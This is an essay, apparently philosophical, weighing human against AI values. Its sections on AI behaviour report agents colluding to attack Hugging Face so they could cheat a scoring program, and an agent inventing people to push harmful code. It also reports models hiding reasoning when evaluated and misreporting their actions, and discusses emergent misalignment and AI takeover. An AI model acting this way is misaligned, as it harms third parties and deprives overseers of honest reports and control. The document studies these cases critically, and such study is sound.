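Most people who love wilderness want to preserve lions, gazelles and the way they live. That way of life involves pain, but they don't want the pain itself. Some people speculate that a gazelle's brain releases painkillers when a lion catches it. If that turned out to be true, most wilderness lovers would be relieved, whereas someone who wanted gazelles to suffer would be disappointed.

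People who want to keep nature wild don't have to be indifferent to animal suffering either. In the rule for weighing harms against costs (w × h > c), a wilderness lover's *c* includes whatever she thinks is lost when people take charge of nature. She may give the gazelle's pain considerable weight and still leave the lion alone. Some people who talk about letting nature take its course surely are indifferent, since it is a convenient belief, but a volunteer who spends 31 hours a week looking after injured wallabies is hardly one of them.

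This motive could nevertheless outlast the motives behind factory farming. Many people who buy chicken might accept a cheap substitute, but someone who values wild predation wants lions that hunt and wouldn't accept a lion that eats cultivated meat in an enclosure. Better technology may make it cheaper and safer to help gazelles, but it won't remove this objection. The objection would disappear only if people thought about wilderness longer and changed their minds.

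### Spreading life beyond Earth

At present, the dispute makes little difference to most wild animals, because nobody knows how to improve an ecosystem much. Tomasik worries more about what people will do once they are far more powerful. They might *terraform* other planets, changing the air and temperature so that plants and animals could live there. They might practise *directed panspermia*, sending microbes to lifeless worlds in the hope that life will develop. Or they might run computer simulations containing creatures that can feel. He fears they will do these things without giving much thought to the animals.

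A rough calculation shows why this matters to a total utilitarian. Sleegers and colleagues cite an estimate of 1,000 trillion wild fish. Suppose that a fish's life is, on average, bad, but only a thousandth as bad as an ordinary person's life is good. The fish would then outweigh the happiness of eight billion people by

1,000 trillion ÷ 1,000 ÷ 8 billion = 125 times.

If the average fish has a slightly bad life, giving ten other planets oceans like Earth's would increase the total bad roughly elevenfold. But creating those oceans would be one of the best things anyone had ever done if the average life were good by the same amount. The result depends on whether the average is above or below zero, which Groff and Ng found the model could not establish.

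Most of the reasons for leaving Earth's nature alone don't support copying it on other planets. A lifeless planet has no tigers to save and no animals whose independence people could violate. Someone who values untouched places might even want to leave Mars as it is. So a person can consistently defend the Serengeti and oppose building another one. Tomasik similarly urges humanity to think twice before spreading wildlife to new places in Reducing Suffering's *Why Vegans Should Care about Suffering in Nature*.

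People also might not fill other planets with wildlife. They say they love nature, but they have removed much of it from Earth when they wanted the land for something else. If they did terraform a planet, they might do it mainly to have air to breathe, and the suffering of its fish would be unintended.

An AI system that didn't share the human preference for wilderness could do much better or much worse. Barnett counts that preference against human values, but an AI that lacks it may have no concern for animals either. If it cared about them and understood ecology well enough, it might eliminate parasites and find gentler ways to control populations. If it cared only about generating electricity, it might cover the rainforest with solar panels. That would end the suffering of the animals there by ending their lives, and whether it was an improvement would depend on how good those lives had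 been. An AI could also replace nature with something worse, such as vast numbers of digital minds in constant distress.

Nobody knows whether the average life in the wild is good or bad, which is a reason to avoid changes that people can't undo. If people leave a forest standing, they can still change it later, but they may never be able to restore it once its species are gone. Life that they release on another planet could be just as hard to remove. This caution favors keeping Earth's wild places and leaving lifeless planets empty for now.

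## How AI systems behave on the same tests

Bad human values are a reason to hand control to AI only if some AI system would do better. Researchers have begun to check this by giving *language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tests that economists and psychologists designed for people. Developers train these models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward them for answers that people like, so their answers are likely to have something in common with people's.

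### Sharing money

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (*Benevolent Dictators?*, 2025) had eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, play the dictator game. They worded the request in ten ways and repeated each wording ten times, which gave up to 100 answers per model in each condition. Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When the models did not split it equally, they tended to give away more than half. The main exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, which kept the larger share more often than the others.

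However, some of this generosity depended on trivial details. Gemini gave away far more when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. It also gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people usually give a smaller share. Several models became more generous when the researchers added the standing instructions that DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot. Claude stayed close to an equal split whatever the researchers changed.

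*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than people in the dictator game. In the public-goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than people but Qwen contributed less, so a model that looks generous in one game can look selfish in another.

### Punishing

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 AI "agents", which were four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) playing many different characters. Each participant saw how someone had divided 30 points with another player. The participant could accept the division or give up a set number of their own 10 points, between 0 and 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. If the divider kept 16 points and the participant had to give up 5 to punish him, punishment destroyed 21 points and nobody gained any.

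People punished more often as the division became more unfair, and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models punished much more. o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times those of people, so where half of people would punish, it would punish about 92% of the time. The models also treated a 16–14 split almost as severely as a 20–10 split, and the price generally affected them less. GPT-3.5 even punished more often when it cost more.

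A retributivist who believes in proportionate punishment would object to taking everything from someone who kept one point more than his fair share. This was the only penalty the game allowed, but people often declined to use it when it seemed too harsh.

Models look much gentler when they can do something other than punish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a public-goods game in which players could also reward one another. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, while the models punished between 0 and 0.88 times. Llama 3.3 70B nevertheless contributed about as much as people did (18.7 tokens against 18.3). However, the paper also reports that *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, became free-riders.

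These experiments used different models, but the choices available probably explain part of the contrast. Liu's participants could not reward anyone, so they could react to unfairness only by punishing. People's behaviour also changes with the options, as List found when he let players in the dictator game take money.

Models may also be more forgiving when they are the victims. In the *ultimatum game*, the second player can reject the first player's offer, leaving both with nothing. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* found that GPT, Llama and Qwen would accept lower offers than people would. The players in Zurich, by contrast, punished more when they were the ones cheated. But the models had no use for the money, so a mean offer took nothing from them, and accepting it doesn't show that they are less vengeful.

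### Animals

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison on animals. Speciesism is discrimination based on species. The researchers tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that the team considered speciesist, such as a remark about how soft a pigskin jacket feels. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but called only 34% of them morally wrong.

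The models were least likely to condemn statements about the most common practices. They condemned 28% of the statements about eating meat and 49% of those about fur. Newer models did not reliably condemn more of the statements than older ones. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21%, and the rate for Gemini fell by about six percentage points with each version.

No people took this part of the test, so it can't show that the models care less about animals than people do. Someone who eats meat every day might well condemn fewer than 34% of the statements. For a direct comparison, Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven models three tests that earlier researchers had given to Americans:

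| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with speciesist statements, from 1 to 7 | Average of 3.6 (1,122 people) | Averages from 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Saving one person or up to 100 dogs or pigs | Adults strongly favoured the person (224 people), and children did so much less (249) | Almost always saved the person |
| Saving a person or a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities | Favoured the person (296 people) | No preference |

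When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities than the person, five of the seven models chose the chimpanzee. This suggests that they gave more weight to mental ability than to species, though the question may have prompted that answer by drawing attention to ability. People who think intelligence shouldn't determine whose life matters would find this more alarming than an ordinary preference for humans.

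In another experiment, the researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models went along with the phrase about 59% of the time when the animals were pigs, cows or chickens, but refused 95% of the time when they were cats, dogs or dolphins. The most likely explanation is that English-speaking people write very differently about these two groups of animals.

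The test has less to do with wild animals. The models condemned 38% of the statements about hunting, but hunting is something people do, so this doesn't show whether a model would protect a gazelle from a lion or leave a starving vole alone. A model that condemns deer hunting might still support preserving wolves.

Answering questions about animals is also different from acting on their behalf. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that earlier tests scored only text, so they could not show what a model would do with tools such as a booking system. It found, as its title indicates, that an AI travel agent would book a bullfight.

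### Stable preferences

If answers change with the wording, a model may not have values in any useful sense. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), looked for something more stable by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then tested whether the choices fitted a *utility function*, which gives each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*) such that a model prefers A to B when

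u(A) > u(B).

No such numbers exist for a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and a model that tossed a coin for each pair would be perfectly consistent with probability

10! ÷ 2⁴⁵ ≈ 1 in 10 million.

A model is very unlikely to rank many outcomes consistently by chance. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models made more coherent choices. They interpret this as the emergence of real value systems, and warn that training a model to behave differently on the surface may not change those values.

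A sceptic can accept the pattern and reject that interpretation. A novelist can answer hundreds of questions consistently on behalf of a character without sharing the character's wishes, and a model trained on human writing might do something similar. Forcing a choice can also make a model appear to have a preference. The seven models chose the midpoint of the scale when the person and the chimpanzee had equal abilities, but if they had had to pick one, the researchers would have recorded a preference. To show that the numbers describe real values, researchers would need to use them to predict what models do when given tools and a task.

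Coherence is also not the same as goodness. A dictator who wants all his enemies tortured may have perfectly consistent preferences.

### Why kind answers are weak evidence

A model that gives away imaginary money loses nothing, so its cost *c* is zero in the rule for weighing harms against costs (w × h > c). It would choose the generous option even if it gave the other player a weight of only 0.01. A person in the Danish experiment gave up money he could have spent. People answering surveys, including the one about eternal punishment, also have nothing at stake, but researchers can solve that problem by paying them. It isn't clear what researchers could offer a model.

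Models also learn what evaluators approve of. A developer who rewards fair-sounding answers will get a model that recommends fair splits, however it behaves in other situations. Jotautaitė and colleagues assume that their survey questions were already in the models' training data, which may also have shown which answers people consider enlightened. This makes the models' tolerance of factory farming more informative in one respect, because they hadn't learned to hide it, though that may only mean that no one had trained them to.

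Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that a model has good values. If a good model passes the company's tests 99% of the time, and a bad one passes 95% of the time because it usually recognises them, the probability of good values after a pass is

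(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%.

The pass has taught the company almost nothing. After a failure, the probability of good values would fall to about 17%.

These doubts do not show that the kindness is fake, just as people behaving better when watched does not show that all human decency is a performance. A model that behaves well whenever it might be in a test could behave well most of the time, provided that it can't tell tests from real use. But a system with the final say over important decisions would be able to tell that it was no longer in a test.

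### When bad training spreads

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code could make it behave badly far outside programming. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this included its answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Later teams produced it in three families of models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. A very small change to a model's internal numbers was sometimes enough to cause it.

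*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then altered the model's internal activity in a way that they associated with honesty, which reduced the share of misaligned answers to between 21% and 24%.

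This is the closest the evidence about AI systems comes to showing malice. Indifferent advisers have no reason to prefer harmful advice when they lose nothing by giving good advice. If a model regularly gives the harmful answer in that situation, it is behaving as though it gave the other person's welfare a negative weight. It may only be imitating a villain, having learned that role from the bad examples, but with access to a hospital's computers it could do as much damage as if the malice were real.

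Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that after narrow training, some questions brought out much more bad behaviour than others. A developer who tested only questions that brought out little of it could therefore miss the problem. A model's internal response to a question before the training helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

Even if a model had good values when people chose it, a later update meant to make it better at selling investments might change them. This complicates the premise that people could obtain an AI with better values. People's characters can change too, but a bad experience at work rarely makes someone hostile to humanity as a whole.

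### The attack on Hugging Face

Besides giving AI systems questionnaires, researchers can observe what they do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI *agents*, copies of a model that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, could break into practice software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

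Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that they could not complete in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to cheat the program that would score them. An AI system sorted the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and could assign several reasons to each:

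| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access to shared computer systems | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the practice software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

None of these reasons is a wish to hurt Hugging Face. The agents were mostly pursuing a task, and they gave the company's interests so little weight that many attacked it without a clear idea of how this would help. They also misunderstood the scoring program, which did not check for the kind of cheating they were trying to hide and would have given full marks to the answers they already had.

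Some agents did hesitate. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided shutting down or deleting the company's machines but continued with the rest of the attack. When one agent proposed emailing a stranger to get access to data, a second objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. A completely indifferent system would have had no reason to hold back, unless it was following learned rules without caring about the people they protect.

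Agents that had doubts usually continued anyway. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its instructions, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Searches of about 1,300 records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human or otherwise reporting what was happening, but none did. More than 90% of the agents using the message board during the main attack joined in, whereas 26 of the 40 men (65%) in Milgram's first experiment continued to the end. But nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so their agreement is more like one person making the same decision hundreds of times than like hundreds of people agreeing.

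The agents treated one another much better than they treated Hugging Face. Some risked their own chances of success to get results that might help the others, though a few agreed only under pressure. In a public-goods game this would count as admirable cooperation, but the agents were cooperating to cheat. AI systems that are generous to one another won't necessarily be generous to people. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, so they may have been applying that training in the wrong place.

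The evidence about motives is less solid than it looks from the numbers. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. The agents' written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced them.

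### Fake identities and unauthorised work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, found a similar problem later that month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

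In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the volunteer in charge to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says several of the attempts came close to succeeding.

AISI concludes that the agent acted to complete its task and that deception was a by-product. Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. AISI had given it internet access and switched off some of the safeguards that normally prevent misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. In others, it had everything it needed to solve the task properly and misbehaved anyway. The misbehaviour in those runs looks more like indifference, because a harmless method was available, though the agent may not have realised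 it would work.

It is also unclear whether the agent knew that the volunteer was real. Recognising a test can excuse an agent's bad behaviour as well as make its good behaviour less impressive. If the agent thought it was deceiving a fictional character, it resembled the participants in Milgram's laboratory who doubted that the learner was in pain. An agent that knew the volunteer was real and lied to him for a test score would be a much worse candidate for running a government.

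OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But according to Transformer, OpenAI also considers Astra much harder to monitor than its earlier models, and Astra often recognises when it is being tested. Together, these make it difficult to know whether its values have improved or it has only become better at passing tests.

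Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

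Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. This suggests that the model pursued its task too hard rather than acted out of malice, since it was trying to do the user's work. Misreporting that work is harder to excuse. An agent might hide a failure because it wanted to please its user, as an anxious employee would, or only because it had learned that good reports earn rewards.

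## Barnett's argument that human control is no better by utilitarian standards

An AI system that pursued its own goals might still produce a good future if those goals were worthwhile or if achieving them made many minds happy. In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AI systems people should be content to see spread through the universe, and guessed that this was the most important question in moral philosophy at the time.

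Christiano observed that many people feel they should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. He thought this feeling came from comparing AI with children, and that comparing AI with companies would be just as accurate. An optimist imagines automated children filling space with some strange machine version of art. Christiano found it no less realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo filling space and maximising profit, or whatever its pursuit of profit had turned into. He thought both comparisons were poor and wanted people to examine the AI itself.

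Christiano also warned against confusing an AI that can be harmed with an AI that wants good things. An automated PepsiCo might be conscious, in which case people should not mistreat it, but that would be no reason to give it the galaxy. He worried that developers would soon be able to make AI systems so good at seeming sympathetic that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster.

Still, he thought some unaligned AI systems would make good successors. Suppose researchers simulated evolution on a computer until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than humanity, and then handed that civilisation the world. Its members would not be trying to do what people want. But if they had come about in much the same way as humans did, it is hard to see why their future should be worth much less than humanity's.

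Christiano's test for a good successor was demanding. He had to prefer giving it control to a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the successor has to be worth more than

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

His guess for unaligned AI in general was far lower. He estimated that such an AI, pursuing its own goals, might recover about 25% of the value that people would lose by failing to align it, and said more thought could move the figure down to 0% or up to more than 90%. He still preferred an aligned AI to even a promising successor, mainly because an aligned AI would keep humanity's options open.

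### What people would do with obedient machines

Christiano hoped that people with an aligned AI would take the time to work out what kind of world is worth creating. Matthew Barnett doubts they would. In a December 2023 essay, he predicted that people who had solved intent alignment would use it mostly to increase their own consumption.

His main evidence was a chart of American household spending in 2019, in which voluntary gifts and charity made up 3.1% of the total. Most of the rest went to things like housing and cars. An aligned AI would in effect make its owners much richer. Barnett saw little reason to think wealth would make them selfless, since people today are many times richer than their ancestors and still spend most of their money on themselves and their families. He also pointed to the many people who dislike causing animals to suffer but keep eating meat.

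A company could try to sell an AI that worked for the good of all sentient beings, but Barnett expected few customers. Employers want workers who do the job they were hired for, and someone who insisted on serving humanity as a whole would have trouble getting hired.

Household spending is a narrow measure of what people would do with the universe, though, as Barnett partly acknowledged. It leaves out what they do together through taxes and laws. California's vote on caged hens showed that people can make kinder decisions as voters than as shoppers. If governments ended up allocating the stars, the 3.1% figure might be far too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic, since much of what people give away does not go where a utilitarian would send it.

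### Can people run out of selfish wants?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the risks of AI, questioned whether selfish spending would keep its share of the total. He asked Barnett to picture civilisation a million years from now and suggested that once everyone was vastly richer, selfish desires would be fairly easy to satisfy. Most of the remaining money would then go to moral aims, since people can spend almost any amount on them.

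Let *Y* be a person's income and *S* the most that she can find a selfish use for. The share left over for other purposes is

1 − S ÷ Y.

If someone earns $1 billion a year and runs out of selfish ways to spend money at $10 million, she has 99% of her income left over, even if her character has not improved.

Barnett replied that it was very unclear whether selfish wants could be satisfied in this way. People have become much richer over the centuries without obviously giving away a larger share of their income. In the formula, *S* has risen along with *Y*, and if the two keep rising at the same rate, the share left over will never grow.

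The disagreement is therefore about whether *S* eventually stops growing. History supports Barnett, but only for the rise from poverty to ordinary modern prosperity. Nobody has seen how a whole population would spend a thousand times as much wealth. People can eat only so much, but there may be no limit to what they will spend to have something better than their neighbours have.

Ryan Greenblatt suggested in a separate discussion that even this rivalry might do little damage. People who compete for status might want fine land on Earth or the best-looking stars, which account for little of the universe's computing power. If such people held 90% of wealth and people who wanted to create good lives held 10%, the altruists could buy most of the computing power cheaply. This would not work if people competed for status by owning computing power, which Greenblatt considered unlikely.

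Wei Dai was not especially optimistic about human nature. He worried less about selfishness than about moral and philosophical mistakes, and found it scary how most people form their moral views. He also thought conflict and wasteful races might use up much of the universe's resources. If he is right, generous people could still do terrible things with the money left over.

### Machines that enjoy making paperclips

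Even if people would waste most of the universe, AI systems with other goals might waste more of it. Barnett compared the two possibilities in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (April 2024). He considered whether a total utilitarian might prefer AI that shares human preferences because it might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create other conscious beings. He thought neither reason was strong.

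An AI with a peculiar goal could still be conscious. Barnett imagined a civilisation of machines that take real satisfaction in making paperclips. A person's longing for a luxury watch is fairly arbitrary too, and a utilitarian still counts her pleasure when she gets it. He also doubted that consciousness is rare. It seems to have evolved separately in people and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, and the leading theories explain it by kinds of information processing that machines could also do. He added that whether AI workers were conscious would depend mostly on whether conscious or unconscious ones were cheaper to run, largely regardless of whether humans or AI systems were in control.

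Barnett thought people set a low standard for creating conscious beings. Few are total utilitarians, and apart from having children, most show little interest in adding happy minds to the universe. When they create conscious creatures, they usually do it to use them, as farmers do with chickens. People also have moral beliefs that interfere with utilitarian plans, such as a concern for wilderness. An AI system that cared less about wilderness could build data centres on protected land and run an immense number of conscious minds in them.

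Barnett expected an unaligned AI to know what people mean by right and wrong, because it would have learned from human writing. It might therefore pick up utilitarian ideas from people but not their objections to those ideas.

Protecting nature is a weak example of how human preferences conflict with utilitarian goals. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so people could keep every forest and still leave almost all of the solar system's energy for happy minds. Their love of wilderness would cause a large loss by utilitarian standards only if they also insisted on leaving other planets and stars untouched.

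AI systems that learn from people could also pick up their prejudices. This apparently happened with language models, which were more willing to go along with killing pigs than killing dogs. Learning from people gives some reason to expect AI values to be about as good as human ones, but not to expect them to be better.

### The answer under three moral views

Barnett did not judge the matter by total utilitarianism alone. He also considered *species preservationism*, the view that the survival of the human species matters most, and a view on which the people who matter most are those alive now or soon to be born. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives his best guesses for each:

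| Moral view | Is it valuable to align AI with human preferences? | Is it valuable to delay advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, with a focus on the long-term future | Unclear, and plausibly about neutral | Unclear, and plausibly neutral if the purpose is alignment |
| Species preservationism | Clearly yes | Clearly yes, if AI poses any real risk to the species |
| Concern for present people | Clearly yes | Probably not, if the risk of extinction or something as bad is below 1 in 3 |

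Alignment does well on the last two views because people very much want to stay alive, and AI that shared their preferences would try to keep them alive. Barnett rejects species preservationism as a prejudice in favour of one species, but he finds both total utilitarianism and concern for present people convincing. He therefore supports useful work on alignment. He mainly objects to slowing AI down.

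His tolerance for risk in the bottom row comes largely from the hope that AI would cure diseases and slow ageing. He cites models by the economist Chad Jones, in which longer lives can justify much larger risks than extra wealth usually can. Suppose a woman can expect to live another 40 years without advanced AI. If AI has a 1-in-3 chance of killing her immediately, she breaks even when surviving would give her 60 years, because

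2/3 × 60 = 40.

If surviving would give her several hundred years, the gamble looks excellent to someone who cares only about how long she can expect to live. A species preservationist would object that it has a 1-in-3 chance of ending humanity.

None of these verdicts recommends letting AI take control. Total utilitarianism comes closest, and there Barnett claims only a rough tie.

### Happiness by accident or on purpose

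Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett about where most value would come from. In the comments under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argued that the vast majority would come from people or AI systems that deliberately set out to create good lives, and that any happiness produced as a side effect of making and consuming goods would be tiny by comparison. Christiano had made a similar point about his own essay, saying that an AI that wants to create an object that happens to be conscious probably won't create much valuable experience, because nobody is trying to.

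Let *a* be the share of resources that goes to deliberately creating good lives, and suppose that each unit spent this way produces *D* times as much well-being as a unit spent on anything else. Deliberate efforts then account for

aD ÷ (aD + 1 − a)

of all well-being. With *a* at 3.1%, the figure for gifts and charity, they account for about half of the total if *D* is 31 and 97% if it is 1,000. If *D* is that large, it hardly matters that people spend most of their money on themselves. Selfish AI systems would have the same failing anyway. What matters is how much each side's altruists would spend and how well they would spend it.

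Barnett denied that motive affects the value of an experience. If an AI gives itself an extremely intense pleasant experience for purely selfish reasons, a utilitarian should value that as much as the same experience in a mind that an altruist created. Greenblatt answered that selfish people would pursue only their own happiness, and there are only about ten billion of them, while altruists could create far more minds. He also expected AI trained by current methods to want certain outcomes in the world rather than pleasant experiences for itself.

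In response to the point about numbers, Barnett argued that if alignment leads to a small population of very rich people, a total utilitarian might prefer a large enough population of poorer AI systems. This supports his case only if the AI systems would multiply and could feel something, and he and Greenblatt disagreed about how likely that was.

### Would thoughtful people agree?

Greenblatt also expected that people who lived much longer, became much smarter and thought carefully about morality would reach fairly similar conclusions, and would agree more with one another than with AI systems. He feared that training would leave AI with messy and oddly specific values.

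He roughly guessed that leaving control to other people would achieve 5% to 20% of the value of a future that followed his own considered values, and that leaving it to unaligned AI would achieve 1% to 5%. This is a surprisingly gloomy defence of human control, since he expected most of the value to be lost either way.

Barnett asked Greenblatt what about the human species made him willing to trust other humans. Barnett doesn't believe in objective moral truths, and he saw no reason why the many ways to reflect should all lead to the same conclusions. Greenblatt conceded that he was relying on broad intuitions and some vague historical analysis.

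There is little evidence that reflection leads people to agree. A single class on the ethics of eating meat moved some students in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging. But Kant and Bentham thought about punishment for much longer than any student and still disagreed. This doesn't refute Greenblatt, who has in mind extra centuries of reflection and greater intelligence, but it suggests that careful thought alone may not be enough to produce agreement.

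Convergence might not help a total utilitarian even if it happened. Greenblatt said he cared about whatever he would endorse after reflection, which he thought might be only vaguely utilitarian. If thoughtful people all came to agree that the sum of well-being isn't what matters, he could be satisfied with the result while a total utilitarian was horrified.

### One value in a million

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, found it "pretty wild" to think that unaligned AI would serve total utilitarian values better than people would. Some people are known to be total utilitarians, but nobody knows what an unaligned AI would value. He illustrated the point with a toy model in the same comments.

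Suppose there are a million possible values that a mind with human moral concepts could hold, and that humanity holds 1,000 of them, including total utilitarianism, with equal weight on each. An aligned AI then gives total utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI draws its own set of values at random from the million. If it draws *n* values, total utilitarianism has an *n*-in-a-million chance of being among them, and would get a weight of 1/*n* if it were. The expected weight is

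(n ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ n) = 1/1,000,000.

The number of values an unaligned AI has doesn't change the average weight it gives total utilitarianism. An AI with a single value has a one-in-a-million chance of caring only about total utilitarianism, while an AI with many values is more likely to include it but gives it less weight. An aligned AI gives it, on average, 1,000 times as much weight as an unaligned one.

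This huge advantage depends on the AI's values being a completely fresh draw. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI that learned from human writing simply keeps the human set. The expected weight becomes

0.5 × 1/1,000 + 0.5 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/2,000,

and the human advantage shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 2. Shah offered the model to show why losing known values is bad if everything else is equal, and it does show that. It can't show how much would be lost in practice, because nobody knows how closely AI values would follow human ones.

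To do better than people, AI would have to care more about total utilitarianism than people do. Barnett thought it might, because creating lots of good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of mind might come up with, just as many civilisations might build pyramids because the shape is simple. Shah replied that simplicity was probably not the main reason some people are utilitarians, since they also feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. Shah doubted that rewards in training would feel like anything to a model, because in current training an outside procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers according to how well it did, and the model never receives the score.

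He also challenged Barnett's argument that AI might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism. He replied that AI might equally lack the intuitions that support it, and that an AI with neither kind would not be a utilitarian. Barnett denied that the two possibilities were equally likely but did not explain why in that exchange.

### Why trust the next generation?

In his best reply to Shah, Barnett asked why people should fear a change of values when machines replace them but not when their own descendants do. He argued that nobody knows what the next generation will value either, and that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 years ago, so it could easily fade.

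Shah agreed that this could be a real loss. He thought it would be pretty bad if our descendants believed in glorious wars and enslaving their enemies, especially if they could act on those beliefs across the universe. But he expected future people to share much more with him than an unaligned AI would, because their background would be more like his. Parents and schools also pass on values, so his argument doesn't require values to be innate.

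His toy model can include this difference. Suppose the next generation has a 90% chance of keeping today's values, an unaligned AI has a 10% chance, and values are drawn afresh otherwise. The next generation then gives total utilitarianism about nine times as much expected weight as the AI. If both chances were 50%, there would be no reason on these grounds to prefer the next generation. The comparison with generations shows that being human isn't valuable in itself to a total utilitarian, but it doesn't show that AI would preserve what people care about as well as their children would.

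Barnett also tried other cases, including genetically engineered people, human minds copied onto computers, and a conscious alien species that arrived through a portal. Shah did not worry much about the first two. He worried more about the aliens than about an unaligned AI of human ability, because people would have less control over them. But they worried him less than unaligned AI in general, because they would not be superintelligent. His answer depended on both the newcomers' values and how much power they would have. A child who grows up with terrible values can usually do only limited harm, and other people can argue with her or vote against her.

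### Docile machines don't seize power

Late in the discussion, it became clear that Barnett and Shah had been imagining different kinds of AI. Barnett expected developers to keep training AI to be polite and useful even if every alignment researcher quit. By "unaligned", he meant only that a system did not fully share the preferences of its makers or users. Human employees are unaligned in this sense, since they would hardly need a salary if they wanted exactly what their employer wants, but most of them are docile. Shah thought that building AI like that would count as fairly successful alignment.

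Later evidence partly supports each of them. Language models usually split imaginary money fairly, as Barnett might have predicted. He had already guessed that GPT-4 was more utilitarian than the average person. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave the company's interests very little weight once they had a task to complete.

The pleasant behaviour of ordinary AI systems is also a poor guide to the values of those that would take over. Greenblatt suggested asking what AI systems would want given that they had seized power, probably against some resistance. An AI as obedient as a good employee would be unlikely to do that, so the systems that did would tend to be those whose training had gone more seriously wrong. Barnett's picture fits better with a future in which AI systems gain influence gradually, by earning and spending money as people do.

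### A weak reason with enormous stakes

Barnett and Shah disagreed less about the probabilities than the length of their exchange suggests. Barnett accepted some weak reasons to expect people to be more utilitarian than unaligned AI. He put the chance that alignment work makes the future worse, by total utilitarian standards, above 30% and perhaps above 40%. Shah agreed that alignment work was plausibly harmful by those standards, but considered his own reasons much stronger than Barnett's.

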